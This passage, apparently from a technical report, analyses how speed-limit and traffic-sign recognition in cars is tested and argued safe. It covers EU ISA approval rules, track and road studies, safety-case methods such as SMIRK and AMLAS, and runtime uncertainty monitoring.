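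A minimum share of the drive must be in the dark, but there is no separate pass threshold for that part. A car could show the wrong speed limit on 40 of the 60 km driven in the dark, scoring 33% there, and still pass with exactly 90% overall, as long as it made no mistakes by day and the errors were spread over the three road types.

Rain and fog have no minimum share. A system only has to meet the requirements when the weather does not affect the visibility of signs and there is no direct blinding sunlight. The signs must also be undamaged, uncovered and in clear view for at least one second.

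The European Commission justifies these restrictions by calling ISA a "best-effort driver assistance system". It names damaged signs and bad weather among the causes of ambiguous speed information, and leaves the driver responsible for obeying the limit. It does not expect a system to interpret speed limits better than an average human driver. That standard is defensible for a driver aid, but passing the test does not show how well a system recognises signs on foggy nights.

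In a separate test of individual signs, the testers put up at least three different numerical speed limit signs that are missing from the car's map, and the car must show each limit no later than two seconds after passing the sign. Three successes are weak statistical evidence, because the true error rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence, assuming the signs are independent and the car passes each one once. For all other numerical signs, the manufacturer only has to supply documents.

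The regulation also separates training data from test data. If a system relies on machine learning, the manufacturer may drive the car beforehand to prepare it, but not on any part of the test route. However, the manufacturer has to agree to the route in advance, so it could still check the map data for those roads.

### What the regulation counts as correct

The correct answers come from a catalogue in Annex II, which lists the speed-limit signs of each member state. For every sign, it gives the limit the system should show in six categories of vehicle, from cars to heavy lorries. Besides numerical signs, the catalogue covers signs that end a limit and signs that imply one, such as those at the start of a motorway or a town. The system also has to identify which country it is in, because the start of a motorway means 120 km/h for a car in Belgium, 130 in Czechia and 140 in Bulgaria.

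The catalogue sometimes accepts an answer that is legally wrong. The expected answer for the sign at the entrance to a Belgian town is 50. In regions where the legal limit is 30, a system may show 30 if it can identify the region, but 50 also counts as correct. An evaluation against the legal limit would count 50 as a dangerous error in those regions.

The distance score also leaves out stretches where the limit depends on a partly hidden, badly turned, missing or ambiguous sign. This resembles the lenient counting rule in the previous section, but the manufacturer can also ask the testers to include any such stretch where the system gets the limit right.

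Suppose that 60 km of a 400 km drive depend on such signs. On the other 340 km, the car shows the right limit for 304 km, or 89.4%, which is slightly too low to pass. It also shows the right limit on 30 of the 60 difficult kilometres. If the testers add only those 30 km to the 340 km, the score rises to 334 out of 370, or 90.3%, and the car passes. Over the full 400 km, it showed the right limit for 83.5% of the distance.

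The consolidated text of September 2023 lists one amendment, Delegated Regulation 2023/1675, which left the thresholds and test procedures unchanged. The original regulation called for an assessment of ISA by the end of 2025, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. That assessment would compare ways of alerting the driver, such as sounds and vibration. Manufacturers have to supply data for it on how often drivers switch ISA off or override it, but not on how often the displayed limit is wrong. *Article 14 Review and reporting* (2020), from the EU's general vehicle safety regulation, requires the Commission to evaluate the error rate in real driving as part of a later review.

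### Scoring by distance and by limit change

In June 2026, the British test centre Thatcham Research published results for three cars that it had driven for a little over 4,500 miles in total. It scored each car by distance, as the EU does, and by whether the car showed the right limit each time the limit changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives both scores:

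| Car | Right limit, share of distance | Right limit, share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The MG was wrong at about one change in four, but on only 8.7% of the distance. The two error rates would be the same if each wrong limit had lasted until the next change and the stretches between changes were equally long. The MG's wrong limits must therefore have lasted only about a third as long as an average stretch, and the BMW's about a sixth. Either the errors mostly affected short stretches, such as roadworks or villages, or the cars soon corrected the limit.

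Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, suggests a minimum score of 90% by change in speed limit, which only the BMW would have reached. This would be closer to what drivers notice, but unlike the distance score, it would miss errors made where the limit has not changed, such as when a car picks up the limit for an exit lane halfway along a stretch of motorway.

The tests also found cars displaying limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. According to FleetPoint's *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform*, Al-Ani wants manufacturers to filter out such readings. A filter would stop cruise control from acting on them, but the car would still lack the correct limit. The filter would also miss more plausible errors, such as reading a 30 as a 50.

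These errors would matter more if the car enforced the speed limit. In July 2026, InsideEVs' *EU Wants To Use Satellites To Automatically Prevent Your Car From Speeding* described a reported proposal for cars that cut engine power when the driver exceeds the limit. The EU has no official plan to require this. If it did, the threshold would have to come from a hazard analysis, because the Commission chose 90% for an aid that drivers can ignore.

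### Seventeen cars on a test track

Tests on public roads show how a system performs in normal traffic, but testers cannot easily control the signs. For *Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars* (*Energies*, 2021), Babić, Babić and colleagues put up their own signs on a 1.2 km road on the University of Zagreb campus. They tested 17 cars from 14 brands. Twelve of the cars were built in 2020 and the rest between 2014 and 2019, so all of them predate the EU rules.

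Seven signs counted towards the results: speed limits of 50, 60, 90 and 100 km/h, and three "no overtaking" signs. They were new, at least 100 metres apart and clearly visible. Each car drove past them at 40 to 60 km/h in sunny weather, without other traffic, while a researcher noted what the car displayed. The team then altered the signs in eight ways and repeated the drive once for each:

| Signs | Shown correctly | Shown wrongly | Not shown |
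|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73% | 5% | 22% |
| Red border covered in black | 59% | 5% | 36% |
| Small changes to the symbols, first version | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| Small changes to the symbols, second version | 4% | 14% | 82% |
| Last digit or symbols covered in white, or symbols mirrored | 34% | 3% | 63% |
| Half the sign covered (three versions), or graffiti | at most 1% | at most 2% | 98% to 100% |

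The cars misread unaltered signs 5% of the time, but the published results for each car show that all six errors were on speed limit signs. The error rate for those signs was therefore 6 out of 68, or almost 9%. Four of the 17 cars misread the 90 sign; one, for example, displayed 30.

The share of signs that the cars did not show, 22%, overstates the perception problem. Seven cars never displayed a "no overtaking" sign in any scenario, probably because their manufacturers had not included it. These cars account for 21 of the 26 missing displays, so most of the misses probably come from the specification rather than from the camera or the network.

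The differences between cars look smaller without the "no overtaking" signs. Across the seven unaltered signs, the cars' scores ranged from two to seven. Ten of the 17 cars showed all four speed limits correctly, and three cars made six of the ten speed-limit errors. Babić and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between cars, but their test included the "no overtaking" signs, so the difference partly reflects which functions the manufacturers chose to offer.

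Although conditions in Zagreb were close to ideal, seven cars would have failed the EU's later requirement to show every numerical sign in the test. The reason is unclear because the manufacturers supplied no technical details. For instance, a car that combines its camera with a map might reject a limit of 100 on a campus road even if the camera reads the sign correctly.

Small alterations were more dangerous than large ones. When half of a sign was covered, the cars almost always showed nothing, which leaves the driver no worse off than without the system. The first version of the small alterations caused wrong readings 27% of the time. Nine of the 17 cars misread the altered 60 sign, and the other eight showed nothing.

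These errors are hard to judge because one of the changes used black paper to make a 60 look like an 80, and a person driving past might also read 80. None of the altered signs would count under the EU rules, which exclude signs with significant damage or partial covering. But dirt and vandalism can produce similar changes on real roads, so a developer needs to know how often they make the system report a wrong number instead of no number.

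The study shows that cars on the market misread new signs in good weather. It has only four speed limit signs, and each car passed each version once, so it cannot give a reliable error rate for any one car. The overall figure of 21% correct, across all 1,071 possible readings, is of little use because it depends on how many of the nine scenarios used badly damaged signs.

### Qualcomm's evaluation on recorded drives

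Qualcomm's test is far larger. Its 221,068 sequences come from more than 2,500 hours of driving, or about 40 seconds per sequence. The dataset spans over 60 countries. The data are proprietary, so nobody outside the company can check the annotations or test another system on the same signs.

The overall miss ratio (Lazar and colleagues' term for the miss rate) was 0.49%. The average over the three road types would be 0.64% if each sequence had the same weight, but city sequences contain more signs, so the overall figure is closer to the urban ratio of 0.32%. A driver who mostly uses highways, where the ratio was 1.16%, should expect more than twice the overall figure.

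About 80% of the sequences come from clear weather, where the system missed 0.52% of signs. It missed fewer in light rain (0.38%), moderate rain (0.34%), light snow (0.36%) and heavy snow (0.27%). Only fog gave clearly worse results. Lazar and colleagues think that people drive more slowly in rain and snow, which gives the system more images of each sign. Fog affects both sensors because it scatters the laser pulses and reduces the contrast of the camera image.

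Slower driving may also help explain why the system missed fewer signs at night than by day. Signs reflect headlights and stand out against a dark background. But annotators find it harder to confirm distant signs in the dark, so missing labels may hide some of the system's errors. Lazar and colleagues therefore call the night figure of 0.17% a lower bound.

In a separate comparison, adding lidar to the camera raised the detector's average precision from 0.62 to 0.65, and from 0.46 to 0.51 for small signs. There are no miss ratios by weather or light for the camera alone, so the 0.49% miss ratio cannot support a claim about a car without lidar.

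It is also unclear whether this system is meant to run in a car. The paper mentions supplying a vehicle's motion planner, but also describes the evaluation as a check on "the labels used for training". One version of the detector uses ten lidar scans "from the future", which is possible only with recorded data. This suggests that Qualcomm uses at least part of the system offline, to label images for training other models. A developer cannot assume that a smaller network, working in real time without future data, would miss as few signs.

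Other results in the same paper show how much the choice of test data matters. On deliberately difficult scenes, with many hidden signs and rapid changes of viewpoint, the detector and tracker together had a recall of 74%. The miss rate was therefore 26%, over fifty times the headline figure. Precision on those scenes was 71%, so 29% of reports were false. The paper gives no rate of false reports for the large evaluation, and the miss ratio does not include them.

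Region also affects performance. A version trained only on a public dataset from 14 European countries had an average precision of 0.55 on that dataset and 0.38 on Qualcomm's, although both datasets used the same sensors. Training on Qualcomm's data raised the average precision on Qualcomm's dataset to 0.65. The miss ratios are not broken down by country, so the average could hide higher ratios in countries with unusual signs.

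Finding a sign is also easier than deciding whether it applies to the car. The paper tests a simple rule for deciding this, based on the sign's distance from the lanes and its position within the road area. The rule was right for 76% of signs, but 36% of the signs it marked as relevant were not. A speed-limit display depends on finding the sign, deciding whether it applies, and reading the number correctly, and the miss ratio covers only the first of these steps.

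### Three percentages for one car

The EU's threshold of 90%, the 73% of unaltered signs in Zagreb and Qualcomm's 99.5% (one minus the miss ratio) do not form a ranking:

| | EU approval drive | Zagreb track test | Qualcomm evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | kilometres | passes of a sign | annotated signs |
| Success | the car has the right limit | the car shows the right sign | the system finds the sign |
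| Misread number | an error for as long as it lasts | one error | no error |
| Report of a sign that does not apply | usually an error for as long as it lasts | not counted | not counted |
| Conditions | day and night, no weather that hides signs | sunny days, new signs | all weather, about 80% clear |
| Use of maps | allowed | possible | does not help detection |

Suppose a car drives 100 km and passes 40 signs that change the speed limit. It detects 39 of them and misreads three of those. Its detection rate is 97.5%, and it shows the right limit for 36 of the 40 signs, or 90%. The score by distance can be higher or lower than both figures, depending on where the four errors happen. If each wrong limit lasts 300 metres, the car shows the right limit for 98.8% of the distance. If one of them lasts for 12 km of motorway instead, the score drops to 87.1%, and the car fails the EU's overall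 threshold.

A developer also cannot convert one percentage into another without more information. Converting a percentage of detected signs into a percentage of displayed limits requires the classifier's error rate and the share of signs that the system wrongly treats as relevant. These rates can differ a lot between conditions, as they did for the dashboard system tested on Indian roads. Converting a percentage of displayed limits into a percentage of distance requires the distance over which each error lasted, because a map or the next sign may correct an error early.

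Unlike a cost matrix, none of the three measures distinguishes between showing a speed limit that is too high and one that is too low. A car that shows 80 in a 60 zone for a kilometre loses as much of its EU score as one that shows 60 in an 80 zone for the same distance.

A developer can calculate all three percentages from the same test drives, separately for each weather and light condition, if the records are detailed enough. For every sign, the developer should record whether the system detected it, what the system read, what the car displayed, and how long any wrong limit stayed on the display. The records should also include any limits the car displayed without a valid sign, and the weather and light at the time.

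## Using the metrics as evidence in a safety argument

A developer who has measured error rates for each condition still has to argue why those rates make the car acceptably safe. A reviewer must be able to find and check the weak points in that argument.

### An argument for a speed-limit recogniser

The table below expands the three claims from the first section. An error is a sign that the recogniser misses or misreads, and each physical sign counts once. The 2% limit is only an example, since a real limit would come from a hazard analysis.

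| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Within its ODD, the speed-limit function creates no unreasonable risk through a wrong or missing limit | claims 1.1 to 1.3 | a hazard that the vehicle-level analysis overlooked |
| 1.1. In every condition in the ODD, the error rate is below its limit | claim 1.1.1, its counterparts for the other conditions, and reasons why the list is complete | a missing condition, such as low sun |
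| 1.1.1. On rainy nights, the error rate is below 2% with 95% confidence | at most 4 errors on 500 signs | a false answer to any of the next three claims |
| (a) The 500 signs represent rainy nights in the ODD | places, dates and rainfall, compared with records from cars in use | most signs come from a few drives |
| (b) The labels are correct | a second, independent annotation | annotators overlooked the signs that are hardest to see |
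| (c) The signs are new to the model and its developers | access records, and a split by sign and by drive | the developer tried several versions on them and kept the best |
| 1.2. If the recogniser stays below its limits, the driver and the rest of the car keep the risk acceptable | hazard analysis, vehicle tests | a speed controller that accelerates to a misread limit |
| 1.3. Outside its ODD, the function switches off or warns the driver | tests at the boundary and beyond it | the car does not notice that it has left the ODD |

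Claim 1.1.1 is based on the calculation that a recogniser with a true error rate of 2% or more would make four or fewer errors on 500 independent signs at most 3% of the time.

Claim 1.1 covers all conditions at once, but it doesn't need a stricter confidence level. If the error rate is too high in even one condition, the recogniser has at most a 5% chance of passing that condition's test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing every test. This reasoning applies only to conditions on the list.

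If any of claims (a) to (c) is false, the result may not hold. For example, if the recogniser makes four errors on 500 signs and a second annotation then finds ten overlooked signs that the recogniser also missed, the error rate rises from 0.8% to 2.7% (14 in 510).

Reusing the test set can weaken the evidence in a similar way. If a developer tries 20 versions of the model, each with a true error rate of exactly 2%, the chance that at least one passes is about 43%, assuming their errors are independent. Versions of the same network tend to fail on the same signs, so the real chance is lower, but the developer can no longer claim 95% confidence.

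### Putting test results, labels and warnings into one number

Safety cases often give the test result as a number and discuss the labels, the ODD and the runtime checks in words. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) combines all four in one calculation.

Their example is a recogniser that tells a car whether there is a stop sign. It fails dangerously if it misses a stop sign and gives no warning that its answer may be wrong. The target is a probability of dangerous failure below 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. Their equations combine to

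$$p_{\text{danger}}\le (p_{\text{test}}+p_{\text{label}})(1-p_{\text{out}}-d_{\text{miss}})+p_{\text{out}}(1-d_{\text{out}})$$

Here p_test is the upper confidence limit on the miss rate in the test, p_label is the share of wrong labels in the test data, and p_out is the share of use outside the ODD. d_miss is the share of misses that the runtime checks flag, and d_out is the share of use outside the ODD that they detect.

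The formula makes two worst-case assumptions. Every wrong label hides a miss, and the recogniser always fails outside its ODD.

Kläs and colleagues add the terms one at a time. The table shows how high p_test may be at each step:

| Included in the calculation | Limit with perfect labels | Limit with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Use outside the ODD in 0.05% of cases | 0.15% | 0.05% |
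| Warnings that flag 30% of misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| A GPS check that detects about half of the use outside the ODD | 0.25% | 0.15% |

On a test set of 100,000 images with stop signs, the first limit permits fewer than 149 misses. (A miss rate of 0.2% would produce 200 misses on average, and the gap between 200 and 149 provides the 99.99% confidence.) If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the limit drops to fewer than 64 misses. A developer who ignored the label errors could therefore accept a recogniser with more than twice the permitted number of misses.

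The same caution applies to the warnings. In the example, the runtime check flags 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, but Kläs and colleagues assume it flags only 30%, because the true share could be that low.

The formula's main use is to show which weakness matters most. If 2% of the stop-sign labels were wrong, the label term alone would be ten times the target, and no test result could support the claim. That error rate is at the low end of what re-annotation found for clearly recognisable objects in street scenes. In that case, checking the labels would help the developer more than retraining the network.

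Some inputs are also less certain than the four-digit confidence level suggests. The calculation assumes 100,000 independent images, and the share of use outside the ODD comes partly from expert estimates. The formula also includes the benefit of warnings but not false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every image would look perfect.

Kläs and colleagues recommend using software that detects unfamiliar images, but they consider it questionable to count its effect in the safety argument, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the ODD. A GPS check is an exception, since a developer can estimate how often it will detect that a car has left Germany.

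### How much confidence a test result adds

In 2019, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, examined the step from a good measurement to good performance on the road. They write this step as an implication. E(s) is the result of a measurement on a sample s, such as the share of tests passed:

$$E(s)>\text{measurement target}\;\Rightarrow\;P(\text{safe output})>\text{required performance}$$

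The test only establishes the left side. The developer has to argue for the arrow, and Burton and colleagues break that argument into four questions. They answer them for ordinary test sets and for a 2017 method by Huang and others, which searches systematically for small image changes that make a network fail:

| Question | Ordinary test set | Systematic search for small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Can it reveal the relevant faults? | overall weaknesses, but not necessarily specific systematic ones | yes, for the kinds of change that it covers |
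| Does the measurement relate to performance in use? | yes, if the test images resemble those in use | unclear |
| Is the sample representative? | it may share the biases of the training data and lack rare cases | the search is exhaustive around each chosen image, but depends on which images the tester chose |
| Does the result extend to all inputs? | only as far as the size and distribution of the dataset allow | no clear method |

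The two methods have different weaknesses, so using both gives more confidence than doubling the size of either, but Burton and colleagues offer no way to calculate how much more.

They also looked for counter-evidence, meaning results that weaken a claim. For example, the usual evidence that a network meets a requirement to detect partly hidden pedestrians is a test set that includes some. They trained a small network on street scenes, covered the lower half of every pedestrian it had detected in 383 test images, and examined its feature maps, which are groups of artificial neurons that each respond to a particular visual pattern.

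Ten of the maps responded to the lower body in 80% to 85% of cases when it was visible, and in only 5% to 25% when it was covered, so parts of the network depend on the legs being visible. If most of the partly hidden pedestrians in a test set stand behind lamp posts, their legs remain partly visible, and a good score is weak evidence of how well the network detects pedestrians behind parked cars.

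This is a good reason to test pedestrians with hidden legs separately, but it does not prove that the network misses them. Burton and colleagues picked these maps because they respond to the lower body, so a drop is unsurprising. They give no miss rate for the covered pedestrians, and in their example image the network still detects a woman whose lower half is hidden. For a speed-limit recogniser, one could similarly cover the first digit of each sign and check whether the answer changes, since an unchanged answer would mean that the network is using something other than the number.

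### SMIRK, a complete published safety case

Few developers publish a whole safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) contains one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Its radar detects objects on a collision course, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian, and a "safety cage" rejects images that differ too much from the training data.

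They followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages:

1. Define the component, its role in the system and the scope of the argument.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the machine-learning component.
3. Specify the data, collect them and check them.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
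5. Verify the model on data that had no influence on training.
6. Integrate the model and test the whole system in its ODD.

The process produces 34 documents and other items of evidence, and each of the last five stages ends with its own part of the argument. In the speed-limit fragment, stage 3 would supply most of the evidence for claims (a) and (b), and stage 5 would supply the test result for claim 1.1.1.

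The developers kept SMIRK's ODD very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, Borg and colleagues describe the resulting safety case as large.

### Where SMIRK's limits came from

The hazard analysis found two dangers. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake. If it brakes for no reason, the driver can do nothing about it, and a crash could be fatal. The main numerical requirements, which apply when a collision is less than four seconds away, were:

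| Requirement | Limit | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | 93% | an example in the AMLAS guidance |
| Miss rate within 50 m | at most 7% | inspired by an earlier study |
| False positives within 80 m | at most 0.1% per image | inspired by the same study |
| Sequences of five images with at most one miss | 99% | adapted from an earlier pedestrian detector |

The much stricter limit on false positives fits the hazard analysis, but Borg and colleagues took the numbers from other work instead and checked by experiment that they suited SMIRK. Such a check can show that a limit is achievable, but showing that it is strict enough would require deriving it from an acceptable accident rate, as Pai does and as Salay and colleagues do.

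The requirement on sequences is a strength because it limits misses that occur close together. It is also stricter than the per-image limit. A network that missed 7% of images independently would pass only about 96% of the sequences, and would need a miss rate of about 3.3% to reach 99%.

SMIRK's rule for counting misses is lenient. A detection with an IoU below 0.5 counts as a false positive, but the pedestrian counts as missed only if the network draws no box at all. If the network draws good boxes around 90 of 100 pedestrians, bad boxes around six and none around four, its miss rate is 4 out of 94, or 4.3%, which meets the requirement. If bad boxes also counted as misses, the rate would be 10%. The lenient rule is defensible for a system that only has to brake, and Borg and colleagues show two badly drawn boxes for which braking would have been right. A sign recogniser needs the stricter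 rule because it has to read what is in the box.

### SMIRK's test slices and errors

The team evaluated the network on the whole verification set and on eight slices:

- pedestrians nearer than 50 metres, and those farther away
- running and walking pedestrians
- pedestrians partly outside the image
- men, women and children

Some slices were chosen for technical reasons and others to check fairness. Engineers from a partner company that had not helped develop the network led the verification.

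The slices for women and children are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because each contains only one computer-generated person. The simulator offered eight pedestrian figures. To keep the data separate, the team used three for development, two for internal tests and three for verification. The verification figures were a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker, and each appears in 616 scenarios.

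The system tests have a gap as well. Borg and colleagues identified 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, direction, distance and speed, and reduced them to 25 scenarios that they say cover every pair of values. But six pedestrians and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot contain them all. A reviewer can identify the missing pairs only because the team published every scenario. For example, the boy never walks straight towards the car.

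Thirteen further scenarios used spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids to test whether SMIRK brakes unnecessarily. But real roads also have animals, bins and shadows, and Borg and colleagues list the limited validity of such simulated negative examples among their main lessons.

The error analysis showed that the safety cage was highly unreliable for close-up images, so the team switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres. The cage also keeps rejecting any object that it has rejected once. A single wrong rejection before the brakes engage therefore prevents emergency braking for that pedestrian, even if the network detects the pedestrian in every image. The network's miss rate does not include such failures, which is a strong reason to test the whole system too.

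### An audit and a risk profile for traffic signs

SMIRK's developers wrote their own requirements, but an outside auditor needs a list that applies to many systems. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff et al., 2023) proposes such a list, with 50 requirements graded by the four integrity levels of ISO 26262. The researchers come from a car-parts supplier, a testing company and the German Federal Office for Information Security.

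They tried out three of the requirements on a standard network trained on the German sign benchmark. The network only classified signs, so the audit did not cover detection:

| Requirement | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs well enough in the worst case | more than 90% accuracy on 2,580 images with simulated heavy rain | about 79%, failed |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | inspection of documents, code and data | passed |
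| Somebody can explain the model's decisions | heat maps of the image areas that influenced the answer, for 60 images per class | passed |

The failure is the most informative result because it shows how a requirement for one condition can stop a system that does well on ordinary images. Alagarswamy and colleagues stress that the 90% threshold is only an example and that experts would need to judge whether the artificial rain is realistic. They trained the network without artificially altered images, so adding rainy ones to the training data would be an obvious first remedy.

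The two passes are weaker evidence. The heat maps showed that the network relied mostly on the centre of the image, but the sign is always near the centre in this benchmark, so almost any working classifier would pass. The maps also cannot show whether the network reliably distinguishes a 60 sign from an 80 sign.

The auditors found that the data was divided into three separate sets. They note that frames from one recording should not appear in different sets, so an auditor using this benchmark should check this for each sign.

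*Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023) applies the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to sign recognition and covers the organisation around the recogniser. NIST hosts the profile, which is marked version 0.0. It assigns responsibilities, calls for test plans that outsiders can audit and recommends tracking metrics both overall and for separate groups of inputs.

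It also calls for tests that show performance "more than 10 times better than a human driver". This target is hard to use without a stated human error rate. The average test person had an error rate of 1.16% on the German benchmark, so ten times better would mean 0.116%. To support that with 95% confidence, a recogniser would have to read about 2,600 independent signs without error in each condition.

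The risk scores in the profile are a poor substitute for measurements. Carlton and Eshete add a likelihood from 1 to 4 to an impact from 1 to 3, and they require a response plan only for scores of 5 or more. A sign hidden by a tree scores 6, or "critical". A wrongly identified sign scores only 4, or "moderate", because they rate it as unlikely. But in the Zagreb track test, production cars misread almost 9% of new, clearly visible speed limit signs. Carlton and Eshete ask developers to update the scores with test data, and a developer with that result would have to raise the likelihood to at least "possible", which would make a response plan compulsory.

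### Components rated as not safety-relevant

A developer may never write a safety argument for a speed-limit display, because the hazard analysis under ISO 26262 can rate it QM (quality management), the class below the lowest integrity level. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at Qualcomm, argues that a QM rating does not justify skipping the analysis of functional insufficiencies.

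The example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component detects whether the car is on a motorway. Suppose the car is on a similar road nearby, and the component wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

The engineers rate the possible injuries as severe and the situation as normally controllable by the driver. Because the situation is also rare, the ISO 26262 table gives QM. ISO 21448, by contrast, calls for an assessment of the remaining risk whenever an event can injure somebody and is not controllable in general, however rare.

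The argument is convincing for learned components, and it applies to a speed-limit display if a driver might follow a wrong speed limit. An analysis could still show that the risk is acceptable, so the extra work need not lead to stricter limits.

The paper then derives numerical requirements for the component, which show how easy it is to overlook units. The component must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five answers per second, it would give 180,000 answers in ten hours. The first requirement would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, while the second would allow only one.

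The paper also gives an example target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so meeting the target requires that no more than one in 1,000 false classifications leads to an undesired event. A safety case would need evidence that this limit is met. The engineers present the requirements as a proof of concept, and in practice somebody would have to reconcile them first.

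### Can numbers carry the claim?

Researchers disagree about how much of a safety argument can rest on measured error rates. Kläs and colleagues give these rates a central role. Like Pai, they argue that a developer can estimate how often a network's systematic faults will become active and compare that estimate with a target. But they pair this with a second argument, that the developer has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

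Burton and colleagues are more sceptical and conclude that existing performance evidence has "only limited value for a safety assurance case". Borg and colleagues cite Willers and others (2020), who go further and argue that accuracy metrics cannot establish safety. In this view, a safety claim has to rest mainly on the system's design, for instance on a second sensor or a limit on what the function can do, with test results only as supporting evidence.

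The main disagreement is over how to treat situations that nobody tested. Kläs and colleagues include them in the calculation and assume that the recogniser always fails there. This accounts for them in principle, but somebody still has to estimate how often they occur, which can't be done from a test set.

How much this matters depends on the target. In the stop-sign example, use outside the ODD takes up 0.05 of the permitted 0.2 percentage points, which leaves room for a useful test. If the target were 2 in a million, the same 0.05 percentage points would be 250 times the target, and even a recogniser that never missed a sign within its ODD could not meet it. The developer would then need a design in which a missed sign rarely leads to harm.

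For a speed limit shown on the dashboard, an error rate of 2% on rainy nights may be acceptable, and a few hundred well-chosen signs can support that claim. If the car also adjusts its speed to the displayed limit, the developer could try to prove a far lower error rate, which would take many more signs. It is probably more effective to change the car so that it never accelerates based on a sign alone, for example by asking the driver to confirm every higher limit. The test results then have to support a weaker claim, and most of the safety argument depends on claim 1.2.

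## Checking in operation that the measured performance still applies

An error rate for rainy nights applies only while the car drives in conditions like those in the test. If the rain gets heavier than any in the test, or the lens steams up, the safety case no longer covers the recogniser's readings. A runtime monitor has to detect this and reject readings that the car should not rely on.

### Conditions, images and the model itself

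Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they check. They built one of each kind for a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing.

The first monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the ODD, which permits, for example, a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles. Engineers can easily verify such rules, but they cover only what a sensor measures. The ODD also requires clear daylight, which the monitor could not check because the dataset has no weather records. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to the images, the position data stayed the same, so the monitor could not react.

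The second monitor checks the image before the network processes it. It measures brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are). It rejects the image if any of the four is outside the usual range for the training images. If each check rejected 1% of ordinary images, the four together would reject up to 4%.

The third monitor compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections in training, so it can react to failures that have no visible cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives a reason for such monitors. An image can look normal and produce a confident prediction even when the features that the prediction normally relies on are missing inside the network.

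### An uncertainty wrapper for traffic signs

An uncertainty wrapper is a separate model that estimates the chance that each of the recogniser's readings is wrong. Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested one on traffic signs in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023).

The wrapper does not need access to the inside of the network. It uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about conditions such as heavy rain or a dirty lens, to sort images into groups with similar error rates. The developers count the errors in each group on separate calibration data and calculate an upper limit for the error rate with 99.9% confidence. On the road, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and reports that group's limit. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 calibration images per group. Even with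 no errors on 200 independent images, the limit would be 3.4%, so small groups always get cautious estimates.

A complete wrapper also checks whether the car is still within the intended area, for example by GPS. The study left this check out because it used only images from within the intended conditions.

The data came from the training part of the German benchmark, which contains 1,307 series of 29 or 30 images, each showing one sign as the car approaches. Because the benchmark has no weather labels, Groß and colleagues added nine kinds of image deficit by software:

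- rain, darkness and haze
- natural and artificial backlight
- dirt on the sign and dirt on the lens
- a steamed-up lens
- motion blur

The study used realistic combinations chosen from German weather records and street locations. It used 522 series for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. Each calibration and test series appeared in 28 different settings, and ten consecutive images were taken from each.

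### Combining several images

The classifier misclassified 7.89% of the test images. Groß and colleagues then combined its outputs by taking the most frequent classification of the sign so far after each new image. This reduced the average error rate to 5.57%, and to 3.69% by the tenth image.

If the errors in the ten images were independent, fewer than 0.1% of the votes after the tenth image would be wrong. The actual rate is much higher because rain and dirt affect the whole approach, as in the runway example.

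The same dependence makes it hard to estimate the chance that a vote is wrong. Suppose the wrapper gives three images a 10% chance of error each. Multiplying the three gives 0.1%, but if mud covers the same digit every time, the true chance is still about 10%. Groß and colleagues compared several ways of combining the estimates using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimated chance of error u and the outcome e (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer):

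$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-e_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Giving every answer the overall error rate of 5.57% would score 0.0526.

| Estimate for the voted answer | Brier score | Part of the score due to underestimated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of the estimates for all images | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Highest estimate so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
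| Lowest estimate so far | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Wrapper that uses the whole series | 0.0356 | 0 |

The product has a better Brier score than the estimate from the current image alone, but it underestimates errors far more than any other method. A developer who looked only at the total score would miss this. The highest estimate is safe but so pessimistic that it scores worse than the overall error rate.

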